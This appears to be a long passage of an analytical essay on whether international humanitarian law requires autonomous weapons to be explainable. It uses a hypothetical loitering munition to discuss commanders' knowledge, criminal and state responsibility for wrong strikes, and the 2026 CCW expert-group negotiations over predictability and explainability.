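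For similar reasons, opacity alone probably doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, which would ban it everywhere. Salmanowitz reports that many experts, including some at the US Department of Defense, think a weapon is not unlawful in itself as long as some uses might be lawful. The ICRC applies a stricter test, under which the weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Even under that test, an army that approved the munition only for surveyed desert would have a good case that it is lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who call autonomous weapons unable to distinguish have misunderstood the principle and ignored how armed forces develop and use these weapons. That seems right at least for the munition in a desert, since the commander does much of the distinguishing by choosing where to use it.

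Kwik and van Engers find no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL, but think that using fully opaque systems is arguably unlawful because they make so many duties difficult or impossible to meet. Opacity comes in degrees, and this argument applies only to fully opaque systems. They suggest that knowing how inputs relate to outputs is probably enough for a commander, and that engineers should do the deeper interpretation during development.

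They also admit that demanding explanations could lead to more deaths. Suppose a second version of the munition is easy to explain but wrongly matches 3% of civilian vehicles instead of 1%. Over an area with 10 armoured and 100 civilian vehicles, 9.5 of its 12.5 matches would be correct, or 76%, compared with 90% for the opaque version. A rule that exists to limit civilian harm can hardly require the worse weapon there. But nobody has tested the opaque version over snow, so its 1% error rate can't be relied on there, and the explainable version might be the only one whose behaviour a commander could work out. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024) reports that the two authors have since proposed a guideline for this trade-off, based on existing principles of IHL.

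The better reading is that the law requires operators to foresee what a weapon will do before they attack, and to understand why it does it only when they can't foresee its behavior otherwise. They need that understanding whenever trials haven't covered the conditions of use, which will often happen in war. A state may also need to know why a weapon acted as it did when it has to investigate what went wrong in a strike, but that is a separate duty.

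### The American view that existing law is enough

The United States accepts more of the inference than its opposition to new rules might suggest. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, it called work on how IHL applies to these weapons critical and said that much more remained to be done. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out three arguments that recur in American statements:

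- Existing law already demands human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
- Fixed standards of control would put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.
- Commanders, operators and others in the weapon's life cycle remain accountable in any case.

Accepting the first argument comes close to accepting the third step of the inference, since a person can't exercise judgement about a strike without some idea of what the weapon will strike. The United States rejects a single threshold for every weapon. In March 2026 its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city, and a rule that treated them alike would be a bad one.

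A duty to know the triggers doesn't have that fault, because what it requires depends on the weapon and the place. Someone searching a town would have to know far more than someone firing at missiles in an empty sky. The word "care" in the American proposal also matters, because it seems to require a commander to read the manual page. If the standard were good faith alone, a commander who never read the page but sincerely trusted the munition would meet it.

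The United States also holds that a commander may use an autonomous weapon against specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Some lawyers agree that a "specific military objective" can be a class of objects, such as tanks of a certain type, while others insist on one identified target. Under the stricter reading, hardly any search for targets by the weapon would be lawful, however well its user understood it. If a class is enough, the user's knowledge of that class matters more, because it replaces knowledge of the individual target.

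The ICRC accepts that existing law contains strict limits, and in August 2026 it told states that draft provisions on predictability and explainability put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. It still wants a treaty because, it says, states read the same rules differently and would benefit from a common text. That is a more natural explanation than the one critics could give, which is that calling for a treaty admits no duty exists yet. Still, without a common text, a commander today has to work out the duty from general principles, and two honest commanders may get different answers.

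### The munition in a desert and in a town

Suppose the commander wants to search for a group of enemy tanks in 25 square kilometres of desert, in clear summer weather. The munition's trials took place in similar conditions. Recent reconnaissance shows no civilians or other vehicles within 40 kilometres of the area.

The commander's main task is to make sure the search area stays free of civilian vehicles until the search ends. If a picture shows none within 40 kilometres, and vehicles can cross the ground at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, none can arrive within 40 minutes of the picture. A 30-minute search must therefore start within 10 minutes of it. With no civilian vehicles present, it hardly matters how often the weapon would mistake one for a target, or why a network responds strangely to harvesters.

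Even here the commander must know something about the triggers. Tank units often bring armoured ambulances, which the law protects but the munition treats as targets. The law also protects a crew that has climbed out to surrender, but the munition would still dive at the tank beside them. The commander needs to know about both risks and have good reason to believe that no ambulance is with the group and no crew is surrendering. A single manual page, a recent picture and an intelligence report might be enough.

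In a town with 10 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same documents would show that about half of the munition's matches would be wrong. The ICRC regards it as indiscriminate to launch a weapon at military vehicles when civilian ones could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Full knowledge therefore makes the attack harder to defend, because a commander who has read the documents can't claim not to have expected civilian vehicles to trigger the munition.

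A better version of the munition would need far more evidence behind it. For 90% of its matches to be right in this town, it could wrongly match no more than about 1 civilian vehicle in 950 (0.95 × 10 ÷ 9,000). Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,800 trials without a mistake, by the rule of thumb for clean test records, on vehicles and streets like those in the town. Even then, no rule establishes that 90% would be lawful. If engineers could show reliably that the network never matches anything without tracks, the commander could count the town's excavators and bulldozers instead of relying on so many trials. An explanation of the network could therefore help show that an attack in the town was lawful, although it wasn't needed for that in the desert.

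A strike can be unlawful even when the weapon correctly identifies its target. Suppose a munition is equally likely to find any of ten tanks first. One stands beside a crowded clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 civilians, and strikes on the other nine would kill none. Under the ICRC's approach, a commander can't justify the attack by averaging the harm to 2 expected deaths, because every possible strike has to be lawful, and 20 deaths for one tank would probably be excessive.

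Lawyers disagree about where one attack ends and another begins, which leaves some room for the averaging argument. The United States considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack, while some participants in the 2022 workshop said that every shot is an attack. But with averaging, parking 90 more tanks in empty fields inside the search area would reduce the expected deaths to 0.2, even though the strike beside the clinic would be as deadly as before. The ICRC's reading avoids this problem. It requires the commander to know what stands next to every tank the munition might find, and what a blast there could cut off, such as water or power.

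Few commanders could learn all that about an inhabited town, let alone keep it current for 30 minutes. They could ask for a much smaller search area, a munition that needs approval before each dive, or a different weapon. If reconnaissance confirms that the town is empty, the task becomes more like the one in the desert, although the cars and cranes the residents left behind are still civilian objects that the commander may not attack.

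## Who must explain an attack afterwards?

If the example munition destroys the wrong vehicle, someone has to find out why. This need is the second legal ground for requiring weapons to be explainable, after the rules on attacks. States must prosecute the most serious violations of IHL, which the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I call grave breaches, or hand suspects over to a state that will. They must also suppress all other violations, for example through military discipline. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) argues that a state can meet these duties only if it can trace a harmful strike back to what particular people did or failed to do.

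An investigation should be prompt, independent, impartial and effective, but the law largely leaves the methods and standards of evidence to each state. Some armed forces assess the results of every strike. Many also have safety investigations for technical mishaps, administrative inquiries to establish facts, and criminal investigations for suspected war crimes.

A wrong strike by the munition could prompt neither a mishap investigation nor a criminal one. If the network gives a bus a score of 0.93 and the munition dives, every part has worked as designed, so people might not report a mishap. They might not suspect a crime either, because nobody meant to hit a bus. Bo and colleagues recommend frequent, routine administrative investigations, partly because these can uncover organisational faults as well as individual misconduct.

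### Which records investigators need

If an autonomous weapon hits a bus, the software may have misidentified it, but someone may also have entered the wrong search area, relied on old intelligence or meant to hit it. Investigators need different records to tell these causes apart.

| Record | What it could reveal | Does it survive the explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures, with times and positions | What the sensors registered, and whether fog or a decoy played a part | Only what the munition transmitted before impact |
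| Scores for each object | Whether the bus passed the threshold, and by how much | Only what the munition transmitted before impact |
| Software version and target profile | Whether the munition ran the software that testers had examined | Yes, if technicians noted it before launch |
| Search area, search time and mode | Whether the munition stayed within its limits, and whether a person had to approve the dive | Yes, at the launch station |
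| Operator's inputs and display | What the operator could see, and whether anyone tried to abort | Yes, at the launch station |
| Orders, forecasts and intelligence | What the commander knew about the area | Yes, at headquarters |

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that loitering munitions are single-use. The records that best explain why one dived at its target are therefore the most likely to be lost. The paper adds that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons' autonomous modes without human oversight, so an outside investigator may not know whether a person chose the target.

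If the last pictures survive, engineers can use them to rerun the decision on a stored copy of the software. They can also edit the pictures, such as by removing a roof rack, and see whether the score drops below 0.90. Explanation methods that are too slow for an operator with 20 seconds are much more useful to an investigator who has several weeks.

The stored copy must be the version that was running during the attack, because networks that give similar results on familiar pictures can give very different results on unfamiliar ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk civilian systems to log events automatically, points towards "model version attestation", or proof of which version was running. The Act does not yet define how to provide that proof.

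If the munition was out of contact, investigators have to work from the wreckage. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics, lists hardware tags among the evidence that can help identify who owned or controlled a drone. A serial number on a fragment could also identify the munition's software version, if the army kept a register linking the two. Engineers could then film a similar bus and run the pictures through that version. This would show how the software tends to respond to such buses, but not what it did that day, because nobody would know the exact angle, heat or dust.

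Designers can reduce the loss. The munition could send one picture and its score just before diving. At 50 kilobytes, this would take 0.4 seconds over a 1-megabit-per-second link, but jamming, a main reason for using the autonomous mode, would block it. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost, and the enemy might find it first. A second drone could film the attack from a distance. An army that does none of this will struggle to explain any strike its munitions make while out of contact.

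The American and British governments have argued that autonomous weapons could make investigations easier because they can automatically record what they do. This is plausible because a log may be more reliable than a frightened soldier's memory. But Bo and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether outside investigators would get the same logs as the military's own investigators. Critics already accuse internal investigations of relying on poor recordings, preferring military sources to civilian ones, and too often calling a strike a regrettable accident.

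### When is ignorance a defence?

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is normally guilty of a war crime only if they committed the unlawful act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly believes that only tanks can trigger the munition has not knowingly attacked a bus that it hits, even if the belief was careless.

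Grave breaches of Additional Protocol I must be "wilful". The ICRC's commentary and some international tribunals interpret this to include recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. Many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness. Scholars still debate whether the ICC could convict someone who foresaw a likely result and accepted it, a state of mind that civil-law countries call *dolus eventualis*.

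| State of mind | Example | Grave breach of the Protocol? | ICC war crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Sends the munition over a convoy of buses in order to hit one | Yes | Yes |
| Near certainty | Launches over a busy quarry that contains a single tank | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows that excavators are working among the tanks, and takes the chance without good reason | Yes, on the ICRC's reading | Probably not |
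| Negligence | Never reads the page on false matches | No | No |
| Nothing to foresee | The munition attacks a kind of vehicle that it ignored in hundreds of good trials | No | No |

The answers apply only if the other elements of the crime are present. Under the Protocol, these include a civilian death or injury, so investigators must also link the munition to the casualties. Some national laws go further and treat certain negligent acts as war crimes, while others leave carelessness to military discipline. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, so their soldiers would mostly face national courts.

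An operator becomes harder to convict the less they understand about the weapon. This is fair to someone whom the army misinformed, but it could also reward an operator for not reading the manual. Good records reduce that advantage. Bo and colleagues report a suggestion that the manual should include the limits set in a weapon review, so that using the weapon outside them would help to prove intent or knowledge. If an operator had signed a training certificate for the munition's current software, few judges would believe that the operator did not know about the excavators. Users may still assume that earlier testers and reviewers worked in good faith.

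Some failures are hard to prosecute even when the person knew better. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence of intent. Lawyers also disagree about whether an operator who sees a weapon dive at the wrong target and does not abort the attack has committed a crime by omission. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

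Article 28 makes military commanders liable if they "should have known" that forces under their control were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable measures. Ignorance is therefore not always a defence, but the rule applies only if those forces committed a crime. A munition cannot have a guilty mind, and if its operator was merely careless, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Some scholars would treat the weapon as the commander's subordinate, but this is hard to reconcile with the GGE's principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

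*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that knowing a system's documented capabilities is different from knowing what it will do, and warns that *Blaškić*, a leading case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, does not support equating the two. Article 28 is a better fit for a commander who ignores signs that operators are deliberately using munitions to attack buses. A commander who personally orders a launch can be liable as a perpetrator, but only under the stricter test of intent and knowledge.

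### The plated bus

Imagine that villagers near the front have welded steel plates over the windows of two buses to protect passengers from shell fragments. On the munition's thermal camera, a plated bus looks much like an armoured ambulance, which is on the list of false matches. The commander knows from reconnaissance that the buses are in the search area, along with 10 enemy armoured vehicles. The munition flies out of range of its data link, hits one of the buses and kills 12 people.

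First, suppose the manual had included the line "Buses with steel plates match. Do not launch near them", and the commander had read it and launched anyway. On average, the munition would match 9.5 of the armoured vehicles and both buses. Ignoring other traffic, the chance of hitting a bus first was about 2 in 11.5, or 17%. That is a serious risk but far from a certainty, so an ICC conviction would be unlikely on this evidence alone. The case for recklessness would be much stronger, unless the commander had a very good reason to launch.

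A higher risk of hitting a bus could change the result. With 1 tank and 20 plated buses, the risk would be about 95%, and a court could reasonably infer that the commander knew the weapon would hit a bus. A commander who makes 20 launches, each with a 17% risk, also has about a 98% chance of hitting at least one bus, although no single launch is likely to hit one. It is unclear whether a court would consider the launches together.

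Now suppose the manual had no such line. It listed armoured ambulances and correctly stated that no bus had matched in trials, but the trials had not included a plated bus. A very alert commander might have noticed that the plated bus resembled an ambulance. But with a learned target profile, nobody can tell from the resemblance how the network will score the bus, and the manual gave the impression that buses would not match. It would be hard to prove that the commander acted recklessly, let alone knowingly.

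Investigators would then have to find out why the warning was missing. If villagers had started plating their buses only that week, the strike may have been an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If such buses had been common for months, the testers should have tested the weapon against one. And if another unit had reported the same mistake a month earlier and headquarters had not passed the report on, the army knew about the danger even though the commander didn't.

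| Who | The manual warned | The manual did not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Possible discipline, or prosecution where recklessness counts; less exposed if the commander knew of the warning and ordered the launch | Probably nothing to answer for |
| Commander | The person most likely to face prosecution or discipline | Little to answer for, unless other reports had given a warning |
| Reviewer and testers | Little, since they found the fault and reported it | Questions about what they tried; a crime is unlikely unless they hid results |
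| State | Strong case for a violation, since its forces disregarded a known weakness | Disputed: it may be an accident or a violation |

Reviewers, testers and developers are hard to prosecute. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A tester who did not think of plated buses had no such purpose. The work may also have taken place years before the war, which makes its connection to the conflict harder to show. A manufacturer that concealed a bad result might be liable under national criminal law or for breach of contract.

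In the second version, an army could simply declare the operator accountable. Moyes objects to this in the discussion by Minor and colleagues, because an organisation can make someone "carry the can" for a weapon they had no way of understanding. Moyes accepts that responsibility for a mechanical or computing fault may lie with the manufacturer, as with a defective bomb, but argues that when the weapon works as expected, the user must understand enough to take responsibility for the result.

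### The case for "explicability"

The campaign group Article 36 wants to make that understanding a legal requirement, which it calls explicability. It notes that civilian law has responded to opaque technology by requiring that systems be explainable and that people who suffer harm receive an explanation. A similar rule for weapons would help investigators and courts, and would prohibit systems that cannot meet it.

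The main civilian model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* explains that people can ask for meaningful information about a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve high-risk systems.

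Researchers have mainly argued over whether a right to an explanation exists, according to *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice largely answered that question for the GDPR in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

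One weakness of the comparison with autonomous weapons is that neither law covers them. The GDPR does not apply to national security activities, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. These exclusions don't settle what weapons law should require, since defence is mostly a matter for the EU's member states, and the AI Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military systems. But campaigners can borrow only the principle from these laws, and have to persuade states to adopt it.

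The two kinds of explanation also differ in timing and audience. The phone customer gets an explanation after the decision and can use it to challenge the result. Minor and colleagues want the user to be able to explain, before launch, what will trigger the weapon. That would help the user avoid a wrong strike, but it wouldn't help the victim's family unless someone also had to answer their questions.

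The phone customer knows who made the decision and can go to court, but the passengers on the bus are dead, and their relatives may live in enemy territory, not know which army fired, and have no court that will hear them. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that any treaty on autonomous weapons should include data protection, because the weapons depend on collecting personal data on a large scale. This argument applies more strongly to weapons that look for particular people than to a munition that scores the shapes of vehicles.

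Explainable software might do little for victims' families if the government withholds its findings. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. People chose the target with help from AI, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. In July, Mabourakh complained in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) that the government had finished its investigation but not published it, and a rule about software would not have required it to do so.

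Article 36's best reply is that the principle is based on how severe the harm is. If someone who is refused a phone contract deserves an explanation, it would be strange to deny one to the family of someone killed by a weapon. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from a similar ethical premise, that when people are killed, others are entitled to make those responsible answer for it.

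This argument supports an army's duty to account for what it did more convincingly than it supports a ban on every weapon whose software nobody can explain. The family could learn who launched the munition, what the manual contained and why nobody had tested a plated bus, even if nobody could explain the network's output. The severity of the harm can also be a reason against a strict ban, which would exclude the munition even where it endangers fewer civilians than an explainable weapon would, or none.

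A narrower ban might cover autonomous weapons whose strikes nobody can reconstruct. It would rule out software that changes in flight without saving each version, and munitions that fly out of contact without a way to preserve their last images. The rule would still be expensive to apply to cheap weapons. But engineers could comply with it now, whereas nobody yet knows how to fully explain what a large neural network does.

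### Can the state answer without explaining the machine?

A state is responsible for its armed forces whether or not anyone can explain the weapon, so one could object that an explanation is unnecessary. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The Rome Statute does not affect state responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that the decision to authorise an attack is attributable to the state because the people who make it are organs of the state. Holding the state responsible therefore does not require proving a guilty mind or interpreting a network.

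The objection is right about whose act the strike was, but responsibility also requires that the strike was unlawful. If the manual warned about plated buses, the manual and the launch order may be enough to show that it was. If the manual gave no such warning, whether the strike was unlawful depends partly on an unresolved dispute that Bo and colleagues describe. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland maintains that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions.

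On the American view, investigators have to show that the army should have foreseen the error. Test plans and earlier incident reports would usually help them more than an account of the network's inner workings. But if the munition destroyed its pictures and the army kept no log, the state can call the strike an unforeseeable malfunction, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise.

Courts could draw conclusions from missing evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed more room for inference because the events took place in territory that only one state controlled. An army has similar control over its weapon's records. If an army launched a munition that could not preserve records, judges might reasonably infer fault, although *Corfu Channel* does not establish such a rule for weapons.

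States could also agree to pay for wrong strikes regardless of fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states, rather than individuals, liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons. If payment did not depend on fault, the families of the bus passengers could receive compensation without proving what the network responded to. The army would still need to find out, because any other munition with the same software might attack another bus.

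## What have states agreed about explainability?

States have not written a treaty that settles whether armies must be able to explain a strike like the one on the plated bus. In September 2026, they agreed on a list of points that a treaty, or a set of voluntary guidelines, might contain. One point is that people can understand how an autonomous weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Until the last day of the talks, the draft also called for these weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, but the final version omits all four terms.

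### The drafts from 2023 to July 2026

In its 2023 report, the GGE asked states to give operators appropriate training and instructions when necessary, but didn't specify what operators should learn. Later that year, the CCW's member states told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty, so states that opposed one could still take part.

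Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks from 2024 and drafted the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. The group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it, according to the abstract of Liivoja's paper in Legal Theory Blog. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking on behalf of 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to a statement quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

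The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains none of the four disputed terms and focuses instead on people's understanding of the weapon. States "should" ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for commanders and operators. A separate part calls for understandable interfaces, and for training on what the autonomous functions can and can't do in the expected circumstances. Together these points would cover most of the example munition's manual page. The text would also have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

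The December wording on understanding requires very little of the weapon itself apart from its interface. An army could train its operators thoroughly on a weapon whose behaviour nobody can work out. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph in March 2026 but argued that adequately understanding a system's effects also depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

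A draft report of 7 July restored these terms. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and also required traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, which earlier rolling texts had contained.

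Paragraph numbers don't reliably identify the same text across these drafts. The paragraph with the disputed terms was number 39 in July, 40 in the version delegates discussed on 2 September, and 39 again a day later.

| Version | Main wording on understanding | Disputed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | None |
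| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Testing in realistic and variable surroundings, alongside the disputed terms | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| Version discussed on 2 September | Expected use and anticipated effects are "understood" | All four, without "adequately" |
| Revised draft, 3 September | The same, but "can be understood" | Kept, with added clarification |
| Report adopted on 4 September | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood" | None |

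### Which words did delegations want?

The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is unofficial and was generated by software from a recording, so it is a better guide to what delegations wanted than to their exact words.

On 2 September, Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted the paragraph to cover predictability, explainability and traceability. Spain called these cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Panama wanted the wording unchanged and said a very large number of states agreed. Ukraine spoke only about predictability and reliability, and called them "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user or commander would want a weapon to have both.

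Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a French proposal to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. Singapore mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph set. A lawyer could read the paragraph without a qualifier as requiring perfect predictability, which no weapon has. But a qualifier would let the user decide how much is enough, and an army under time pressure might accept very little.

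Australia gave a better answer, which was that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's effects within the law. How much predictability and explainability that test requires depends on where the weapon is used, so the example munition could meet it in a desert but not in a town.

The United Kingdom objected that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. It wanted to add "sufficiently" before "predictable", and a second sentence requiring that the system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. Naming the audience would have improved the text, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an operator.

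The British delegate was also willing to drop "traceable" because it is closely related to "explainable". Dropping it would have been a loss, because investigators need a record of a strike even if nobody can explain the score, and engineers can already provide that record.

A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, where Liivoja works, offered a way around the dispute. It proposed putting the substance of each term into the paragraph where it would do some work, instead of listing all of them as labels in one place. Much of that substance was already there:

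- For predictability, the draft prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate.
- For reliability, it had paragraphs on testing, on stable performance and on bias in data.
- For explainability, it called for people to understand the weapon's expected use, effects, capabilities and limitations.

Traceability was the least well covered, so the statement proposed adding a request that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The substance of the disputed paragraph would then remain elsewhere even if the paragraph itself was dropped.

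The same statement raised a less noticed problem with testing. The Chair had deleted the word "variable", so states would no longer have to test in variable environments. Utrecht University and the institute warned that this would allow tests in too narrow a range of conditions, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. The wording on testing could matter more to an operator than the word "explainable". The munition's trials all took place in dry open country in summer, and a rule requiring representative tests would oblige the army either to test it over snow or to say that it doesn't expect to use it there.

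Training was much less contentious. The United Kingdom wanted everyone in the chain of command to be trained, particularly those operating the weapons, and Ukraine stressed that training makes people more competent.

### From "understood" to "can be understood"

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms. According to another United Nations transcript, he accepted that some delegations didn't regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL or share an interpretation of them, but said the paragraph was very important to many others. He had therefore added wording to clarify what the terms required in this context.

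He also made what he called a small amendment, so that states would only have to ensure that the weapon's use and effects can be understood. He explained that an actual understanding is "difficult to ensure".

The change in wording matters because "are understood" describes what people actually understand, so a state would have to train its operators and probably test them. "Can be understood" describes the weapon and the information about it, so an army that prints the munition's manual page but never has its operators read it could meet this standard but not the other.

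The new wording may be stricter in one respect, though. A weapon fails the test if nobody can work out what it will do in a given place, because no amount of training would let anyone understand its effects there. But the wording applies to effects, so it may not require anyone to know why they occur.

Most of the delegations that spoke that day were ready to accept the draft or something close to it. South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood, while Switzerland warned that deleting more of its substance could jeopardise the whole package. Russia welcomed it as a step towards consensus but wanted more fine-tuning. The United States said that its main remaining work was a "technical exercise". It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when it was stating something else.

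### The last day

By the next day, US and Russian opposition had raised doubts about any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The Chair then "stopped the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline while keeping the official date, and moved the meeting to another room for the evening. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th.

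The Washington Post later described the closing stage of the talks, citing documents it had seen and three people familiar with the negotiations. According to a summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left. American and Russian diplomats pushed through deletions that included requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations, and human review, before a strike, of military targets identified by AI. Each side had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

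Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms that the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The following week, Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The deletions are therefore well supported, but the claim about who pressed for which word depends more on anonymous sources.

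The American position has a reasonable basis, because no treaty on the conduct of war uses these four terms as separate legal requirements, and states would interpret them differently. But states could have dealt with this by keeping the terms and labelling them as good practice, as the US delegate had suggested the day before.

The deletions are also surprising given American policy. Directive 3000.09 requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and Tan notes that several of its provisions resemble what the diplomats removed. But a government might accept a rule at home and refuse it abroad because it can change its own policy without other states' agreement. A rewrite of the directive was already under way, although the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September.

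### What the adopted text contains

Ambassador in den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a broad range of risk-reduction measures, all based on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". The report contains no duty of explainability, and this requirement is the closest it comes to one. Human Rights Watch says the text also affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that can't comply with the law.

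The requirement is of some use to operators. The phrase "in different circumstances" makes it hard to rely on one set of summer trials, and nobody can understand the munition's likely effects in fog without knowing how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets there. The requirement helps investigators much less, because the text no longer mentions traceability, and on 3 September the Chair had already cut the paragraph on investigations to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

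Human Rights Watch also reports that references to design and development disappeared. Those references could have helped close the gap in existing law about what developers must find out. Engineers decide years before a launch whether a munition will keep a log or show its operator a usable picture.

The report's definition determines which weapons the requirement applies to. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. According to a third United Nations transcript, the Chair explained before the adoption that a weapon still meets the definition when people choose the class of targets but the weapon itself decides which members of the class to attack. The definition therefore covers the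 example munition.

Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the components that find, check and strike a target may change from one moment to the next. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, and Sari doubts the Chair's assurance that the new wording means the same thing. A changing combination would be a serious problem for an operator, because a manual page describing two cameras and one network doesn't help much if the target data came from another drone with different software.

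### Would "predictable" have been a good standard?

Liivoja's abstract sets out arguments on both sides. Two in favour are that predictability has a basis in existing IHL and that engineers can assess it. They can show a weapon the same scene many times, or many similar scenes, and measure how much its behaviour varies.

The first argument seems the stronger, because no laboratory test can establish what will be on the road when the munition arrives.

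Besides the overlap with related terms, Liivoja lists three difficulties:

- The term is open-ended.
- It is hard to set criteria for it in advance.
- Armed forces benefit from being unpredictable to their enemies.

The third difficulty is the easiest to answer. A weapon can be predictable to its user and still surprise the enemy, just as a commander knows the plan of an ambush and the other side doesn't. Predictability and surprise conflict mainly if a rule requires states to publish what they know about a weapon's triggers, and a duty to inform the army's own operators wouldn't require that.

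The first two difficulties are more serious, as the munition shows. Testers could predict quite accurately that about half of its matches over an area with heavy traffic would be wrong. The munition would be predictable there but unfit for use, so "predictable" is too weak a standard if it means only that people know the error rate. Requiring them to know what each strike will hit is too strict, because that would exclude even the Harpy.

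National policies on military AI largely avoid the term "explainability". For the munition, a substantive rule of the kind Liivoja prefers might read: "Before launch, the user must know which kinds of object likely to be in the area could trigger the weapon, and how often it wrongly matched such objects in tests under similar conditions." A training officer could write an exam question from that rule, and an investigator could check whether the commander had the information.

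A rule like this would be longer and harder to negotiate than a single adjective. States with different views can all accept vague words, but here the vague words also failed to win agreement, so vagueness doesn't seem to have helped much.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

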